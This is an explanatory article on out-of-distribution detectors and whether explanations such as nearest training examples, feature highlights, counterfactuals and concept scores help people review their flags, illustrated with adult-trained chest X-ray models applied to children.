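# Do explanations help people check an AI system's out-of-distribution flags, and how should they be shown?

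## What a reviewer of an out-of-distribution flag has to decide

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and its answers are most dependable on inputs that resemble them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that differs from this training data. Engineers often run a second program, called a detector, beside the model to look for OOD inputs, and a flag is the detector's report that it has found one. In a hospital, factory or bank, the flag may go to a person who has to decide whether to act on it. To help with this decision, researchers have proposed showing explanations such as similar training examples, marked regions of an image or a written reason. How much these explanations can help depends on what the person is deciding.

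### From a score to a decision

A hospital might send a child's chest X-ray to a model trained on adults. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) give a child's X-ray among adult ones as an example of an out-of-distribution input. This mismatch arises easily because public image collections include few children. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* puts their share below 1 percent in NIH Chest X-ray14, a set of about 112,000 images, and at about 3 percent in PadChest, another large set.

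Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues built a detector and tested it on this case (*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, 2024). A neural network turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, called its features. The detector averages the features of the adult training images, then scores each new image by how closely its features line up with that average. The group set the threshold for flagging an image at three standard deviations from the mean score of the training images, so the detector flags the child's X-ray if its score falls outside those limits.

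In Zamzmi and colleagues' test, the detector flagged 85.4 percent of the children's X-rays and 14.9 percent of the adult ones. Its limits would have flagged only about 0.3 percent of the adult images if these had scored like the training images and the scores had followed a bell curve. They add that their method detects a change without identifying its source, which could be the patient's age, the hospital or the imaging technique.

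*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule. For an input x and a model f, the detector computes a score T(x; f). It rejects the input if T(x; f) ≤ γ, where γ is the threshold, and otherwise lets the model's answer f(x) through. Someone has to choose γ, and a higher γ catches more unusual inputs but also rejects more ordinary ones. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how large such a trade-off can be, although its threshold applied to a disease score and not to a score of unusualness. The study tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial program for adult chest X-rays, on 958 children. Raising the threshold from 15 to 44.5 (out of 100) lowered the share of diseased children the program caught from 87.5 to 80.0 percent and raised the share of healthy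 children it cleared from 82.3 to 92.4 percent.

Once the threshold has produced a flag, a person decides whether to accept or override it. Accepting a flag means treating it as right and acting on it, so the radiologist sets the model's answer aside and reads the X-ray unaided. Overriding a flag means dismissing it and keeping the model's output.

### Two questions behind one flag

The patient needs to know whether the model's answer would be wrong, but a flag prompts the reviewer to ask whether the input is really unusual. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treated detecting wrong answers and detecting unusual inputs as two related problems. Researchers still mostly measure them separately, according to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026).

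The distinction hardly matters when an input belongs to a category the model never learned. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that meets its first bicycle, and contrasts it with a system that meets familiar categories at night. Researchers call the first case semantic shift and the second covariate shift. Under semantic shift the model has no correct answer to give, and the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that it should make no prediction. In *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022), a chest X-ray classifier running without a detector discarded none of the foreign images it received. If a detector flags an image of a knee that the classifier has given a lung diagnosis, a reviewer can accept the flag at a glance.

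A chest image from a child is harder to judge when the model was trained on adults. The organs and many of the diseases are the same but the proportions differ, so this is covariate shift, and the model may well be right. It is also unclear how much an input must change before it counts as unusual. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened ordinary photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9, with no clear step at which the photographs became OOD. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) likewise finds the notion of an outlier highly subjective for shifts of this type. The reviewer also has to know what the input is being compared with. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous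 Systems*, give the example of a car designed for European conditions. A Chinese traffic sign falls outside those conditions, whereas a rare European sign falls inside them but may still be missing from what the car's model learned. A detector could flag both signs, but only the Chinese one means that the car is being used outside the conditions it was designed for.

Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should aim to catch the model's errors, and that how unusual an input is serves only as a proxy for error. To test this proxy, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector on 27 sets of OOD images with two network designs. Even when the OOD images showed entirely new categories, the detector caught a median of less than 93 percent of the model's errors, because models also fail on ordinary inputs. Under changed conditions, it caught fewer errors and also rejected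 many correct answers. Reviewers never see the errors on ordinary-looking inputs because those inputs aren't flagged, so explaining the flags can't help recover them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show that common detectors measure either how far an input's features lie from the training features or how uncertain the model's label is. Neither is the same as measuring whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. A network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats, and a feature-distance detector separated the dogs from the known classes with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors that measure uncertainty can also flag photographs from the same source as the training data, because a model's label is often uncertain when a photograph contains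 several objects. So the flag is only evidence, even about whether the input is unusual.

The child's X-ray is again the clearest case in which an input can be out of distribution while the program's answer is still right. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, ran the same Lunit program on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or under, all outside its intended use. For children over two, and leaving out enlarged hearts, it was right on 96.9 percent of images, close to the 97 to 99 percent that the vendor reports for adults. That figure somewhat overstates the program's ability. About nine in ten of those images showed no lesion, so a program that called everything normal would have scored roughly 91 percent, and the radiologist who set the reference answers could see the program's results. Even so, a flag on a typical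 ten-year-old's X-ray would correctly identify the input as out of distribution but would be unnecessary, because the program's answer would probably be right. For children of two and under, the study's counts imply that about one answer in four was wrong. In one healthy four-month-old, the program mistook the thymus, a gland that is large in infants, for diseased lung tissue and a nodule, with an abnormality score of 88 percent.

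The model's diagnosis matters as much as the patient's age. In these patients, the program was right 89.2 percent of the time when it reported a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), but 11.7 percent of the time when it reported an enlarged heart. This is because a child's heart fills more of the chest, so a heart-to-chest ratio that counts as enlarged in an adult can be normal in a newborn. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained heart-size classifiers on four adult datasets and found that false positives among healthy children under 11 rose as the children got younger. A reviewer may therefore need to make opposite decisions about the same flag on the same child, depending on the diagnosis.

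The 2022 accuracy figure is at the high end of what later work has found. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy of 89.7 percent at ages 7 to 14 and 78 percent at ages 2 to 6. Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 studies in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*. Eighteen of the studies reported worse performance on children, with the largest drops in children aged two and under.

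### Four outcomes and their costs

It is better to judge a flag by whether the model would get the input wrong, because the model's answer is what matters in the end. A flag on an input the model would have handled correctly is then a false alarm. Published detector scores, however, usually count any flag on an out-of-distribution input as correct. In the test by Zamzmi and colleagues, for example, every flagged child counted as a success, including any whom a diagnostic model would have read correctly.

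| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Right flag | The model's error goes no further. Cost: the time for an unaided reading. | A wrong answer stands. Cost: a missed disease or needless treatment. |
| False alarm | A correct answer goes to waste. Cost: the unaided reading, and perhaps a fresh human error. | A correct answer stands. Cost: only the time spent on the check. |

*Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) assigns penalties in a similar table for a skin-disease model that can abstain, leaving the decision to a person. A wrong prediction has a penalty of 1, a needless abstention 0.5 and a correct decision 0. The table scores the model's choices, but the same penalties can be applied to the reviewer's. If p is the probability that the model's answer is wrong, the average penalty is p for overriding the flag and 0.5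 × (1 − p) for accepting it, so accepting has the lower penalty whenever p is above one third. Using the figures for all the children in the study by Shin and colleagues as a rough guide, the reviewer should accept a flag on a reported enlarged heart (wrong about 88 percent of the time) and override one on a reported pneumothorax (wrong about 11 percent of the time).

The verdict is only as reliable as the penalties, which Guha Roy and Ren describe as simplifications. If letting a wrong answer stand carries a penalty of 5 instead of 1, the dividing line drops to one in eleven, and accepting the pneumothorax flag becomes slightly the better choice. A reviewer who has no idea of p cannot make this choice well, however strongly the detector scores the image as unusual. The base rate, which is the share of all inputs on which the model fails, partly determines p. When the base rate is low, even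 a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong. A reviewer of a flag can over-rely on the detector by accepting a false alarm, or on the model by overriding a correct flag. The rate at which people agree with the detector doesn't measure either kind of over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people can do well with an accurate system just by complying with it, without telling its good advice from its bad.

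Overall accuracy and agreement with the detector can hide whether a reviewer catches false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector raises 100 flags, of which 80 are right and 20 are false alarms. Anna accepts all of them without checking. Ben accepts 64 of the right flags and overrides 16 of the false alarms. Both make 80 correct decisions, so their overall accuracy is the same, but Anna agrees with the detector 100 percent of the time and Ben 68 percent. The difference in their checking shows only when accuracy is calculated separately for right flags and false alarms. Anna is correct on 100 percent of the right flags and none of the false alarms, while Ben is correct on 80 percent of each. If the detector moves to a hospital where only 20 flags in 100 are right and both review as before, Anna's accuracy falls to 20 percent and Ben's stays at 80 percent.

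Any test of explanations risks the same error. If an explanation only makes people more willing to accept flags, a study in which most flags are correct will still show an improvement.

### Explaining the flag and explaining the prediction

An explanation of the flag covers why the detector classified the input as unusual, while an explanation of the prediction covers why the model gave its answer. *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) included both in mockups of a pneumonia tool. A heatmap showed the regions that drove a pneumonia diagnosis, and a warning about an unusual X-ray came with pictures of typical training images.

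Explanations of a flag and explanations of a prediction help the reviewer in different ways. Showing images of adult chests beside a child's makes clear why the child's image was flagged, but the reviewer still has to know how a child's anatomy affects this particular diagnosis. A heatmap centered on an infant's thymus doesn't explain the flag, but it may settle the case, because a radiologist can see that the model has mistaken a healthy organ for disease. Most experiments on explanations test explanations of predictions, so they bear on flags only indirectly.

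Explanations of either sort come in a few forms:

- A nearest-example explanation shows the training examples that the model represents as most similar to the input.
- A feature highlight marks the image regions or data fields that contributed most to a score.
- A written explanation puts the reason into a sentence or two.
- An interactive explanation lets the reviewer change the input and watch how the output responds.

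An explanation might help reviewers verify the system by showing them what is unusual about a case, so they can judge whether it matters. But it also takes time to read, and it can make a flag look well-founded whether or not it is. Doctors who tried the mockups disagreed about the warnings themselves, with one calling the caution "quite useful" and another "more of a nuisance than anything". The wider evidence is also mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and counted seven in which the intervention had a positive effect, five in which it had a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Those studies concern advice in general, not OOD flags, and 20 of them used novices.

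The two expectations predict different results for reviewers' accuracy and speed. If explanations help reviewers verify flags, accuracy should rise on both correct flags and false alarms. If they mainly persuade reviewers to accept flags, accuracy should rise on correct flags and fall on false alarms. If they mainly add work, reviewers will take longer and decide no better.

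## How an explanation of a flag is computed

An explanation can help a reviewer check a flag only if it contains information relevant to the check, and what it contains depends on how a program computes it. A small invented example makes the main methods easier to compare. Suppose a model reports whether the heart is enlarged in adult chest X-rays. Its hidden layer, the stage of the network just before the answer, reduces each image to two numbers on an arbitrary scale, one for the width of the heart relative to the chest and one for the height of the lungs. (Real networks use hundreds of numbers, which rarely have such clear meanings.) The model reports an enlarged heart whenever the width is above 6. It was trained on X-rays of six adults and now receives one of a healthy child.

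| X-ray | Heart width | Lung height | Model's answer | Distance from the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult A | 4 | 8 | Normal | 5.00 |
| Adult B | 5 | 8 | Normal | 4.47 |
| Adult C | 4 | 9 | Normal | 5.83 |
| Adult D | 7 | 8 | Enlarged | 4.00 |
| Adult E | 8 | 8 | Enlarged | 4.12 |
| Adult F | 8 | 9 | Enlarged | 5.10 |
| Child | 7 | 4 | Enlarged (wrong) | |

The answers are correct for the adults but wrong for the child, so a flag on the child's X-ray would be right and the reviewer should accept it.

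### Nearest training examples

The distances in the table are already most of a detector. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, score an input x by how far it lies from its k-th closest training example:

r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers from the hidden layer, z is the same list scaled to length 1, and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training list to z, after the same scaling. The detector flags the input if r_k(x) is above a threshold. The invented case sets k to 2 and leaves out the scaling to keep the arithmetic simple. The child's closest adult is D and the second closest is E, so the child's score is the distance to E, which is 4.12.

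The threshold can be set from training data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) does this by computing the same score for each of the n training examples, sorting the scores from low to high, and taking the one at position n(1 − α), where α is the share of training examples allowed to score above the threshold. The six adults score 1, 1, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41 and 1.41. With α at one sixth, the threshold is the fifth score, 1.41, and the child's score is almost three times as high.

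Sun and colleagues tested the method on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. With the threshold set to let 95 percent of ordinary photographs through, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 29 percent of the out-of-distribution ones on average. Another detector, which measures the distance to each category's average, missed 38 percent. When they trained the network to bunch photographs of the same category closely together, the nearest-neighbour detector missed 11 percent.

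The detector has already ranked the training examples, so showing the closest ones to the reviewer takes almost no extra computation. For the child, these are the X-rays of two adults with enlarged hearts, and they may look irrelevant. The ranking always returns something, even when nothing in the training data resembles the input. When the input is truly novel, the poor match explains the flag by showing how far the input is from the training data. But a reviewer who doesn't know this could easily take the two adults as support for the diagnosis, because both have enlarged hearts. Showing the distance as well would help, as long as the reviewer also learns that 1.41 is the normal limit.

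The value of k can cause the opposite confusion. Sun and colleagues used the 50th neighbour for one set of photographs and the 200th for another, whereas a reviewer would look at perhaps three or five. Suppose a hospital's training data included only five children, and the new patient is a child. The five closest examples would look like the patient, but the 50th would be an adult, so the detector could still raise a flag. The reviewer would see a good match and might override the flag, even though five children are hardly enough for the model to learn from.

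Close neighbours also reflect only the information the network has kept. The network from Li and colleagues represents dogs much like cats, so a dog's nearest examples would be full of cats, at short distances. Sun and colleagues measured how well their detector works, but did not study how people use its neighbours to make decisions. Other researchers have shown people nearest examples in experiments on heartbeats and photographs.

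### Which features raised the score

A feature highlight has to divide the detector's score among the features. This is simple in the invented case, because a squared distance is a sum with one term per feature. The child differs from adult E by 1 in heart width and by 4 in lung height, so the squared distance is 1 + 16 = 17. Lung height accounts for 94 percent of it.

Dividing up the model's diagnosis gives the opposite result. The diagnosis depends only on whether the heart width is above 6, so a highlight explaining the prediction would mark the heart and not the lungs. Both highlights are correct. The highlight for the flag shows that the lungs are far too short for an adult, and the highlight for the prediction shows that the diagnosis is based on the heart. A radiologist who saw both could work out that the patient is a child and that the adult limit for heart width doesn't apply. A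 radiologist who saw only one unlabelled highlight could easily mistake an explanation of the prediction for an explanation of the flag.

The shares also depend on which adult the child is compared with. Adult B has a normal heart, and the child's squared distance from B is 4 + 16 = 20, so the heart's share rises from 6 to 20 percent. The child is the same in both comparisons, so a reviewer shouldn't read much into the exact percentages.

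For images, the highlight is usually a heatmap. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) applies the nearest-neighbour idea to each location in an image. It averages the distances from the features at that location to the k closest features in a library built from the training images, which gives a map of the unfamiliar regions. *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) instead finds the closest in-distribution image in the classifier's feature space and builds the heatmap from the difference between the two images. This difference can also include harmless variation, such as one patient standing slightly further to the left.

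Some detectors could confuse a designer because they mix the two kinds of explanation. *GAIA* (2023) detects out-of-distribution inputs by looking for abnormal patterns in attribution gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's prediction is to each feature. A picture of those gradients would still show what drove the prediction, even though the detector used them to raise the flag.

At best, highlighting the cause of a flag shows a reviewer which part of the input is unusual, but not whether that part affects the model's answer. If the same model were also used to detect a broken collarbone, the flag on the child would highlight the same short lungs, which may have no bearing on the fracture. Much of the evidence on how people use feature contributions to make decisions comes from other tasks, such as judging incomes, fraud alerts and apartment prices.

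### Revealing features one at a time

A record with hundreds of fields can have a correct highlight that is still too much to read. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015), in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, proposed giving an analyst one feature at a time, starting with the most telling, until the analyst can decide. Their detector estimates a density f, which is high where ordinary data are common, and it ranks points with a low density as the most unusual. The method they recommend chooses each new feature e_i so that the features on view look as unusual as possible together:

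e_i = argmin over j of f(x_{e_1}, …, x_{e_{i−1}}, x_j)

For the child, lung height comes first because no adult has a value near 4, while a heart width of 7 is ordinary for an adult. A reviewer might well stop checking there.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared this with a "dropout" method, which removes a feature and measures how much more normal the point becomes. Removing lung height would lower the child's score from 4.12 to 1, while removing heart width would lower it only to 4, so dropout also puts lung height first. With two features the methods usually agree, but they can disagree when several features are unusual for the same reason. If the hidden layer also recorded chest width, which is small in a child as well, removing lung height alone would barely lower the score. They found that dropout often gives only a weak signal about which feature should come first.

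The group evaluated explanations with simulated analysts, and no human analysts took part. The simulation used random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. The group trained one forest on the true labels for each subset of the features, so that a forest could estimate the probability that a point is normal from the revealed features alone. The simulated analyst detects an anomaly once this probability falls to a set level (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3), and the quality of an explanation is the number of features the analyst needs to detect the anomaly.

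The tests covered more than 10,000 benchmarks built from seven data collections with between 3 and 11 features. Every method needed fewer features than a random order. The recommended method was never significantly worse than dropout and was significantly better on four of the seven collections. On a set of network-intrusion records with 41 features, it needed about one feature on average. On three collections, it needed clearly more features than an ideal explanation would. When the group replaced the detector's density with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, this difference almost disappeared on all but one collection. This suggests that the method needed extra features mostly because the detector's measure of what is unusual differed from the analyst's, not because of how the method orders features.

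We can learn little about false alarms from these results because the score counts only true anomalies. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the ordering may not help an analyst clear a normal point any faster. Their derivation starts from the aim to "cause the analyst to quickly decide that x is an anomaly", which is as much about persuading the analyst as helping them verify the flag. They give the example of an office worker who looks suspicious because of heavy printing but has an innocent reason for it. The method would present the print count first, and an analyst who stopped there would accept a false alarm. A person may not know how often heavy printing is innocent, whereas a random forest trained on the true labels learns this from the data.

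### The smallest change that removes the flag

A counterfactual explanation of a flag describes the smallest change to the input that would make the detector let it through. In the invented case, raising the child's lung height from 4 to 7 is enough. Adult D would then be 1 away and adult E 1.41 away, so the score would drop to the threshold. The reviewer learns that the X-ray would have passed with taller lungs, which strongly suggests that the patient is a child.

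With a lung height of 7, the model would still report an enlarged heart, but the flag would disappear. The smallest change that would alter the *diagnosis* is reducing the heart width from 7 to 6. The model would then answer "normal", but the detector's score would stay at 4.12 and the flag would remain. If an interface shows only "this would have changed the result", the reviewer can't tell whether "result" means the flag or the diagnosis.

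In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) detect out-of-distribution inputs by measuring how far an input is from getting a different answer. For each other possible answer, they find a counterfactual in the model's hidden layer and measure its distance from the input. They average these distances and divide by the input's distance from the training average. A *low* score means out-of-distribution, because unfamiliar inputs tend to lie close to the boundaries between classes. The child is 1 away from the boundary and 4.45 away from the average adult, which gives a score of 0.22, while the six adults score between 0.95 and 0.99.

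The child stands out here only because of the division. Adult D is exactly as close to the boundary but much closer to the average. So the counterfactual, a slightly narrower heart, doesn't explain why the detector flagged the child and not adult D. Stoica and colleagues present the explanation as a by-product of detection that needs no extra work. That is true of the computing time, but the reviewer mainly gets an explanation of the prediction rather than of the flag.

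Their own display shows more than a single counterfactual. In one example, they trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and gave it an 8, which it classified as a 3. The display shows the closest 3s from the training data and then the closest examples of the other digits. The 8 is closer to the 2s than to the 3s, and it doesn't look much like either. This display is a nearest-example explanation with examples from other classes added. It could address the problem of adults D and E, because the reviewer would also see adult B, who has a normal heart and is hardly any further away.

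On a benchmark of 100 photo categories, the method missed 14 percent of out-of-distribution images, compared with 53 percent for the k-nearest-neighbour score. On a benchmark of ten categories, it missed 26 percent, compared with 24 percent for nearest neighbours. In the digit example, it missed 44 percent of the unseen digits. Stoica and colleagues write that their explanations reduce over-reliance on the model's prediction, but they didn't test this with users, which they leave to future work.

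### Explaining a refusal to predict

Another group has worked on systems that abstain. Such a system has a certainty measure r(x) and withholds its prediction when r(x) is below a limit θ. A low certainty can mean that the input resembles nothing in the training data, or that it is an ordinary input that falls between two classes. Only the former corresponds to an OOD flag, so these results carry over in part. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, look for the counterfactual x′ that solves

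minimize ‖x − x′‖₁ subject to r(x′) ≥ θ

The method minimizes the sum of the changes to all features, which favours changing only a few of them. Raising the child's lung height by 3 gives the smallest sum, and any mixture of changes to the lungs and the heart gives a larger one.

Their experiment is one of the few that check such explanations against a known cause. They added random noise to 30 percent of the features in four sets of medical and chemical records. For the records that the system refused only after they added the noise, they counted how many of the noisy features the counterfactual included. The models classify a record by its closest prototype, a typical example stored for each class. The counterfactuals included 96 to 100 percent of the noisy features when the certainty measure compared the distances to the closest prototypes of different classes, but 45 to 72 percent when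 it was the distance to the boundary between classes.

The figures are low largely because the explanations are short. With the boundary measure, the counterfactuals for the breast cancer records changed about 4 of the 30 features on average. The group also tried a cruder explanation, the closest training record that the system would have accepted. It included every noisy feature, but only because it differed from the refused record in all 30. A reviewer would have to choose between a short explanation that may leave out a cause and a complete one that hardly narrows down the possible causes.

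Explaining a system using only its inputs and outputs is harder still. The method in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) generates many slight variations of a refused input, records which ones the system also refuses, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The explanation is then taken from the tree. This works with any system, but in the same kind of noise test, the features that the tree rated as important included only 18 to 58 percent of the noisy ones, and counterfactuals from the tree included 4 to 50 percent. In one setting, the tree agreed with the system on every refused record but found less than a fifth of the noisy features. A simple stand-in can therefore reproduce a decision and give the wrong reasons for it. *I do not know! but why?* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2023) extends the approach to several types of example and reports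 benchmarks on six data sets.

A semifactual, or "even if", explanation describes a change that would *not* have changed the outcome. For the child, it could be "Even if the heart width were 5 instead of 7, the detector would still flag this X-ray." The closest adults would then be B and A, and the score would again be 4.12. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, search for large changes that involve few features, keep the refusal in place and leave the system no less certain than before. They then repeat the search without the features already used, to get several different explanations.

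In their tests, the explanations mostly avoided the features that had caused the refusal, including only 8 to 21 percent of the noisy ones. This was intended, because an "even if" explanation is supposed to rule features out as causes. The search was less dependable, with 40 to 100 percent of its results valid, depending on the data and the classifier.

Telling a reviewer that a feature doesn't affect the flag can mislead them about the diagnosis. The heart width makes no difference to the flag on the child, but the model's answer depends only on it. At a width of 5, the model's answer would have been "normal", which is correct. A reviewer who hears that the heart is irrelevant may stop looking at the one measurement worth checking. Artelt and Hammer also warn that such explanations can give users the impression that nothing could change the system's behaviour, so they simply accept it. An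 input far beyond the threshold has many valid "even if" statements whether or not the model's answer is wrong, so a long list of them can make a false alarm look as convincing as a correct flag.

All three of the 2022 papers on refusals say that a user study is needed to learn whether people would find the explanations useful. Research on "even if" explanations has since turned to people's preferences, as in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI: The Elaborated Explanations that People Prefer* (2026). But a reviewer can prefer an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

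### Concepts instead of pixels

Few people can interpret a list of hidden-layer numbers, and a heatmap shows where something is without identifying it. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) explains flags with concepts such as "dolphin-like skin" or "wavy surface of the sea". A concept is a direction in the hidden layer, and an input's concept score measures how strongly its features point that way. The reviewer sees a bar chart of the input's concept scores beside the average scores of ordinary images that received the same label. If the model labels an image a dolphin but its score for dolphin-like skin is far from that average, the difference helps explain the flag.

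It takes a test to know whether the concepts really account for what the detector does. Choi and colleagues throw away everything in the hidden layer except the concept scores, train a small network g to rebuild the layer from them, and run the detector on the rebuilt version. They call the result detection completeness:

η = (best AUC with the rebuilt layer − 0.5) / (AUC with the original layer − 0.5)

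AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random ordinary input as more normal than a random out-of-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance. If a detector's AUC drops from 0.90 to 0.86 on the rebuilt layer, the completeness is (0.86 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.9. A completeness near 1 means the concepts hold nearly all the information the detector needs.

A rough version of this test can be run on the child. If lung height is the only concept, the child's nearest-neighbour score is 4 and no adult's is above 1, so the detector still separates the child from the adults. The child and all six adults score 1 if heart width is the only concept, so the detector can't recover the flag.

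Concept separability measures how cleanly the concept scores divide the inputs that the detector flags from those it doesn't. It is high when the two groups have very different average scores and little spread within each group. Lung height also does well on this measure, since the adults average 8.3 and the child scores 4. Heart width does poorly, with scores of 6 and 7. If a set of concepts is complete but not separable, the detector could reproduce its flags from them, but a person looking at the bars would see no obvious difference between flagged and unflagged inputs.

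The main experiment used photographs of 50 kinds of animal and five common detectors. Concepts that the group learned only to explain the classifier preserved almost all of its accuracy, with a completeness of about 0.98, but their completeness for the detectors was only 0.67 to 0.77. This gap is the best evidence so far that explaining the prediction doesn't explain the flag. When the group included the detector in the learning, completeness for the detectors rose to between 0.94 and 0.97.

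The standard scoring of detectors can count a useful flag as an error. In one example from Choi and colleagues, the classifier labelled a photograph of a horse as a collie, and the detector flagged it. They count the flag as an error because horses were in the training data, but for a reviewer the flag was right because the classifier's label was wrong. The concept bars would have helped the reviewer, as they looked nothing like those of a normal collie. In another example, the detector missed an out-of-distribution image because the image scored as high for "furry dog skin" as a real collie.

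The names given to concepts can mislead. The method learns numbered directions without human labels for them, and a person then names them by looking at matching images, for example calling number 90 "dolphin-like skin". If that direction actually responds to smooth grey surfaces, the name will make the detector look more sensible than it is. The method also needs out-of-distribution images to learn from, and these may not resemble those that appear later.

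Choi and colleagues didn't test their explanations on people. They write that a study with human subjects would be the ultimate test, but that it is hard to design. Someone checking a classifier can guess which concepts should matter for a dolphin and compare, whereas someone checking a detector has to know the whole range of normal images, which a handful of examples can't convey. The same difficulty applies to any display of a few training examples. It suggests that reviewers who already know what normal inputs look like, such as radiologists, may get more out of these explanations than novices.

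### Would a person notice the same things?

All these methods start from what the detector responds to. If that differs from what a person would find strange, even an accurate explanation may be hard to use. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a systematic difference of this kind in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detectors on photographs that contained them. Most detectors did better when the ink or chart was similar in colour to the lesion. The k-nearest-neighbour detector, for example, separated photographs with red ink from ordinary ones with an AUC of about 0.86, but only 0.70 when the ink was green, purple or black.

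On photographs of metal nuts, where ink was a defect the model hadn't learned, the same detector scored 0.71 when the ink was similar in colour to the part of the image the model relies on and 0.37 when it wasn't. A score below 0.5 means the detector usually rated the inked nuts as more normal than the clean ones. That test had only 16 inked images, but the pattern held across seven benchmarks. In the skin tests, detectors that use the network's hidden layers scored 0.07 lower on average when the colour was dissimilar, while those based mainly on the model's output scored 0.015 lower.

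The colour itself seems to be the cause. When the group digitally recoloured the charts, most detectors again did worse on the dissimilar ones. The group also added small squares to chest X-rays, in which the heart appears bright. A standard detector found bright squares more easily than dark ones, but after the group darkened the hearts and retrained the models, the detector found dark squares more easily. They think this happens because colour changes mostly fall along directions in the hidden layer that already vary a lot among ordinary images, and many detectors give such directions little weight. Removing the directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors.

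The invented model has an extreme form of the same blind spot. Suppose an adult's X-ray has a large black label stuck across one lung, but the heart width and lung height still come out as 5 and 8. The hidden layer then contains no information about the label. The second-nearest adult is 1 away, so the score is below the threshold and the detector raises no flag. If something else about the X-ray did trigger a flag, none of the explanations could show the label, because they all use the same two numbers. A reviewer who trusted the highlight to mark everything unusual could therefore miss the label.

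These misses matter because the skin classifier's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. It isn't certain that people would catch what the detectors miss. The effect takes its name from an experiment in which many people counting basketball passes by players in white never saw someone in a black gorilla costume cross the scene. Later studies found that people notice unexpected objects more often when the objects resemble what they are watching for, which is the same bias Anthony and colleagues found in the detectors. A dermatologist studying a still photograph has more time than someone counting passes and would probably see black ink. But Anthony and colleagues tested only detectors, so the overlap between what reviewers miss and what detectors miss hasn't been measured.

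## Warnings about unusual inputs in medical tools

Radensky and colleagues came closest to testing explained flags on doctors, using mockups of a pneumonia tool. They ran two studies, and only the smaller one included a warning about unusual X-rays.

### Eight doctors and two typical X-rays

Four radiologists and four other physicians took part in the smaller study. Each looked at the same 26 chest X-rays on slides and thought aloud while deciding. The slides also showed the model's answer ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia") and its confidence. Four of the X-rays had large black borders and looked like children's, and the answer shown for all four was "no pneumonia". On two of them, a short phrase and a red box warned that the input was unusual. The answer was wrong on one of these two and correct on the other, where the flag was therefore a false alarm.

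The right flag also came in a detailed version, with a further slide that explained the warning at more length and showed two example images of typical training X-rays, with and without pneumonia. None of the eight doctors described these images as useful, although three thought they might help in other situations, such as with rarer diseases or junior doctors.

This result applies only to typical examples of the two possible diagnoses, which had no particular connection to the patient. A doctor who reads chest X-rays every week or month already knows what an adult chest looks like with and without pneumonia. The nearest examples might have been several other children, or nothing closer than a small adult. Either would have told the doctor something about how well the model's training data covered such patients, which the X-ray alone can't show.

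Another alert in the same study, which warned about heatmaps that pointed outside the lungs, had a similar problem. Its detailed version showed four typical heatmaps for comparison, which all but one of the doctors found unhelpful or confusing. The doctors had often noticed the strange heatmaps without any alert, and one thought the wording meant that the model had reached "some brilliant conclusion" about an exceptional case. Radensky and colleagues conclude that such an alert should make clear that the model is *less* reliable here. A flag that only calls an input "unusual" needs the same clarification.

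All four non-radiologists wanted the unusual-input warning in a future system, but only one of the four radiologists did. Three of the non-radiologists thought it had improved how they used the model's answers. Radensky and colleagues suggest that non-radiologists rely more on the AI and so have more to gain from learning when it is unreliable. Radiologists can probably also recognise an unusual input, such as a child's chest, without a warning.

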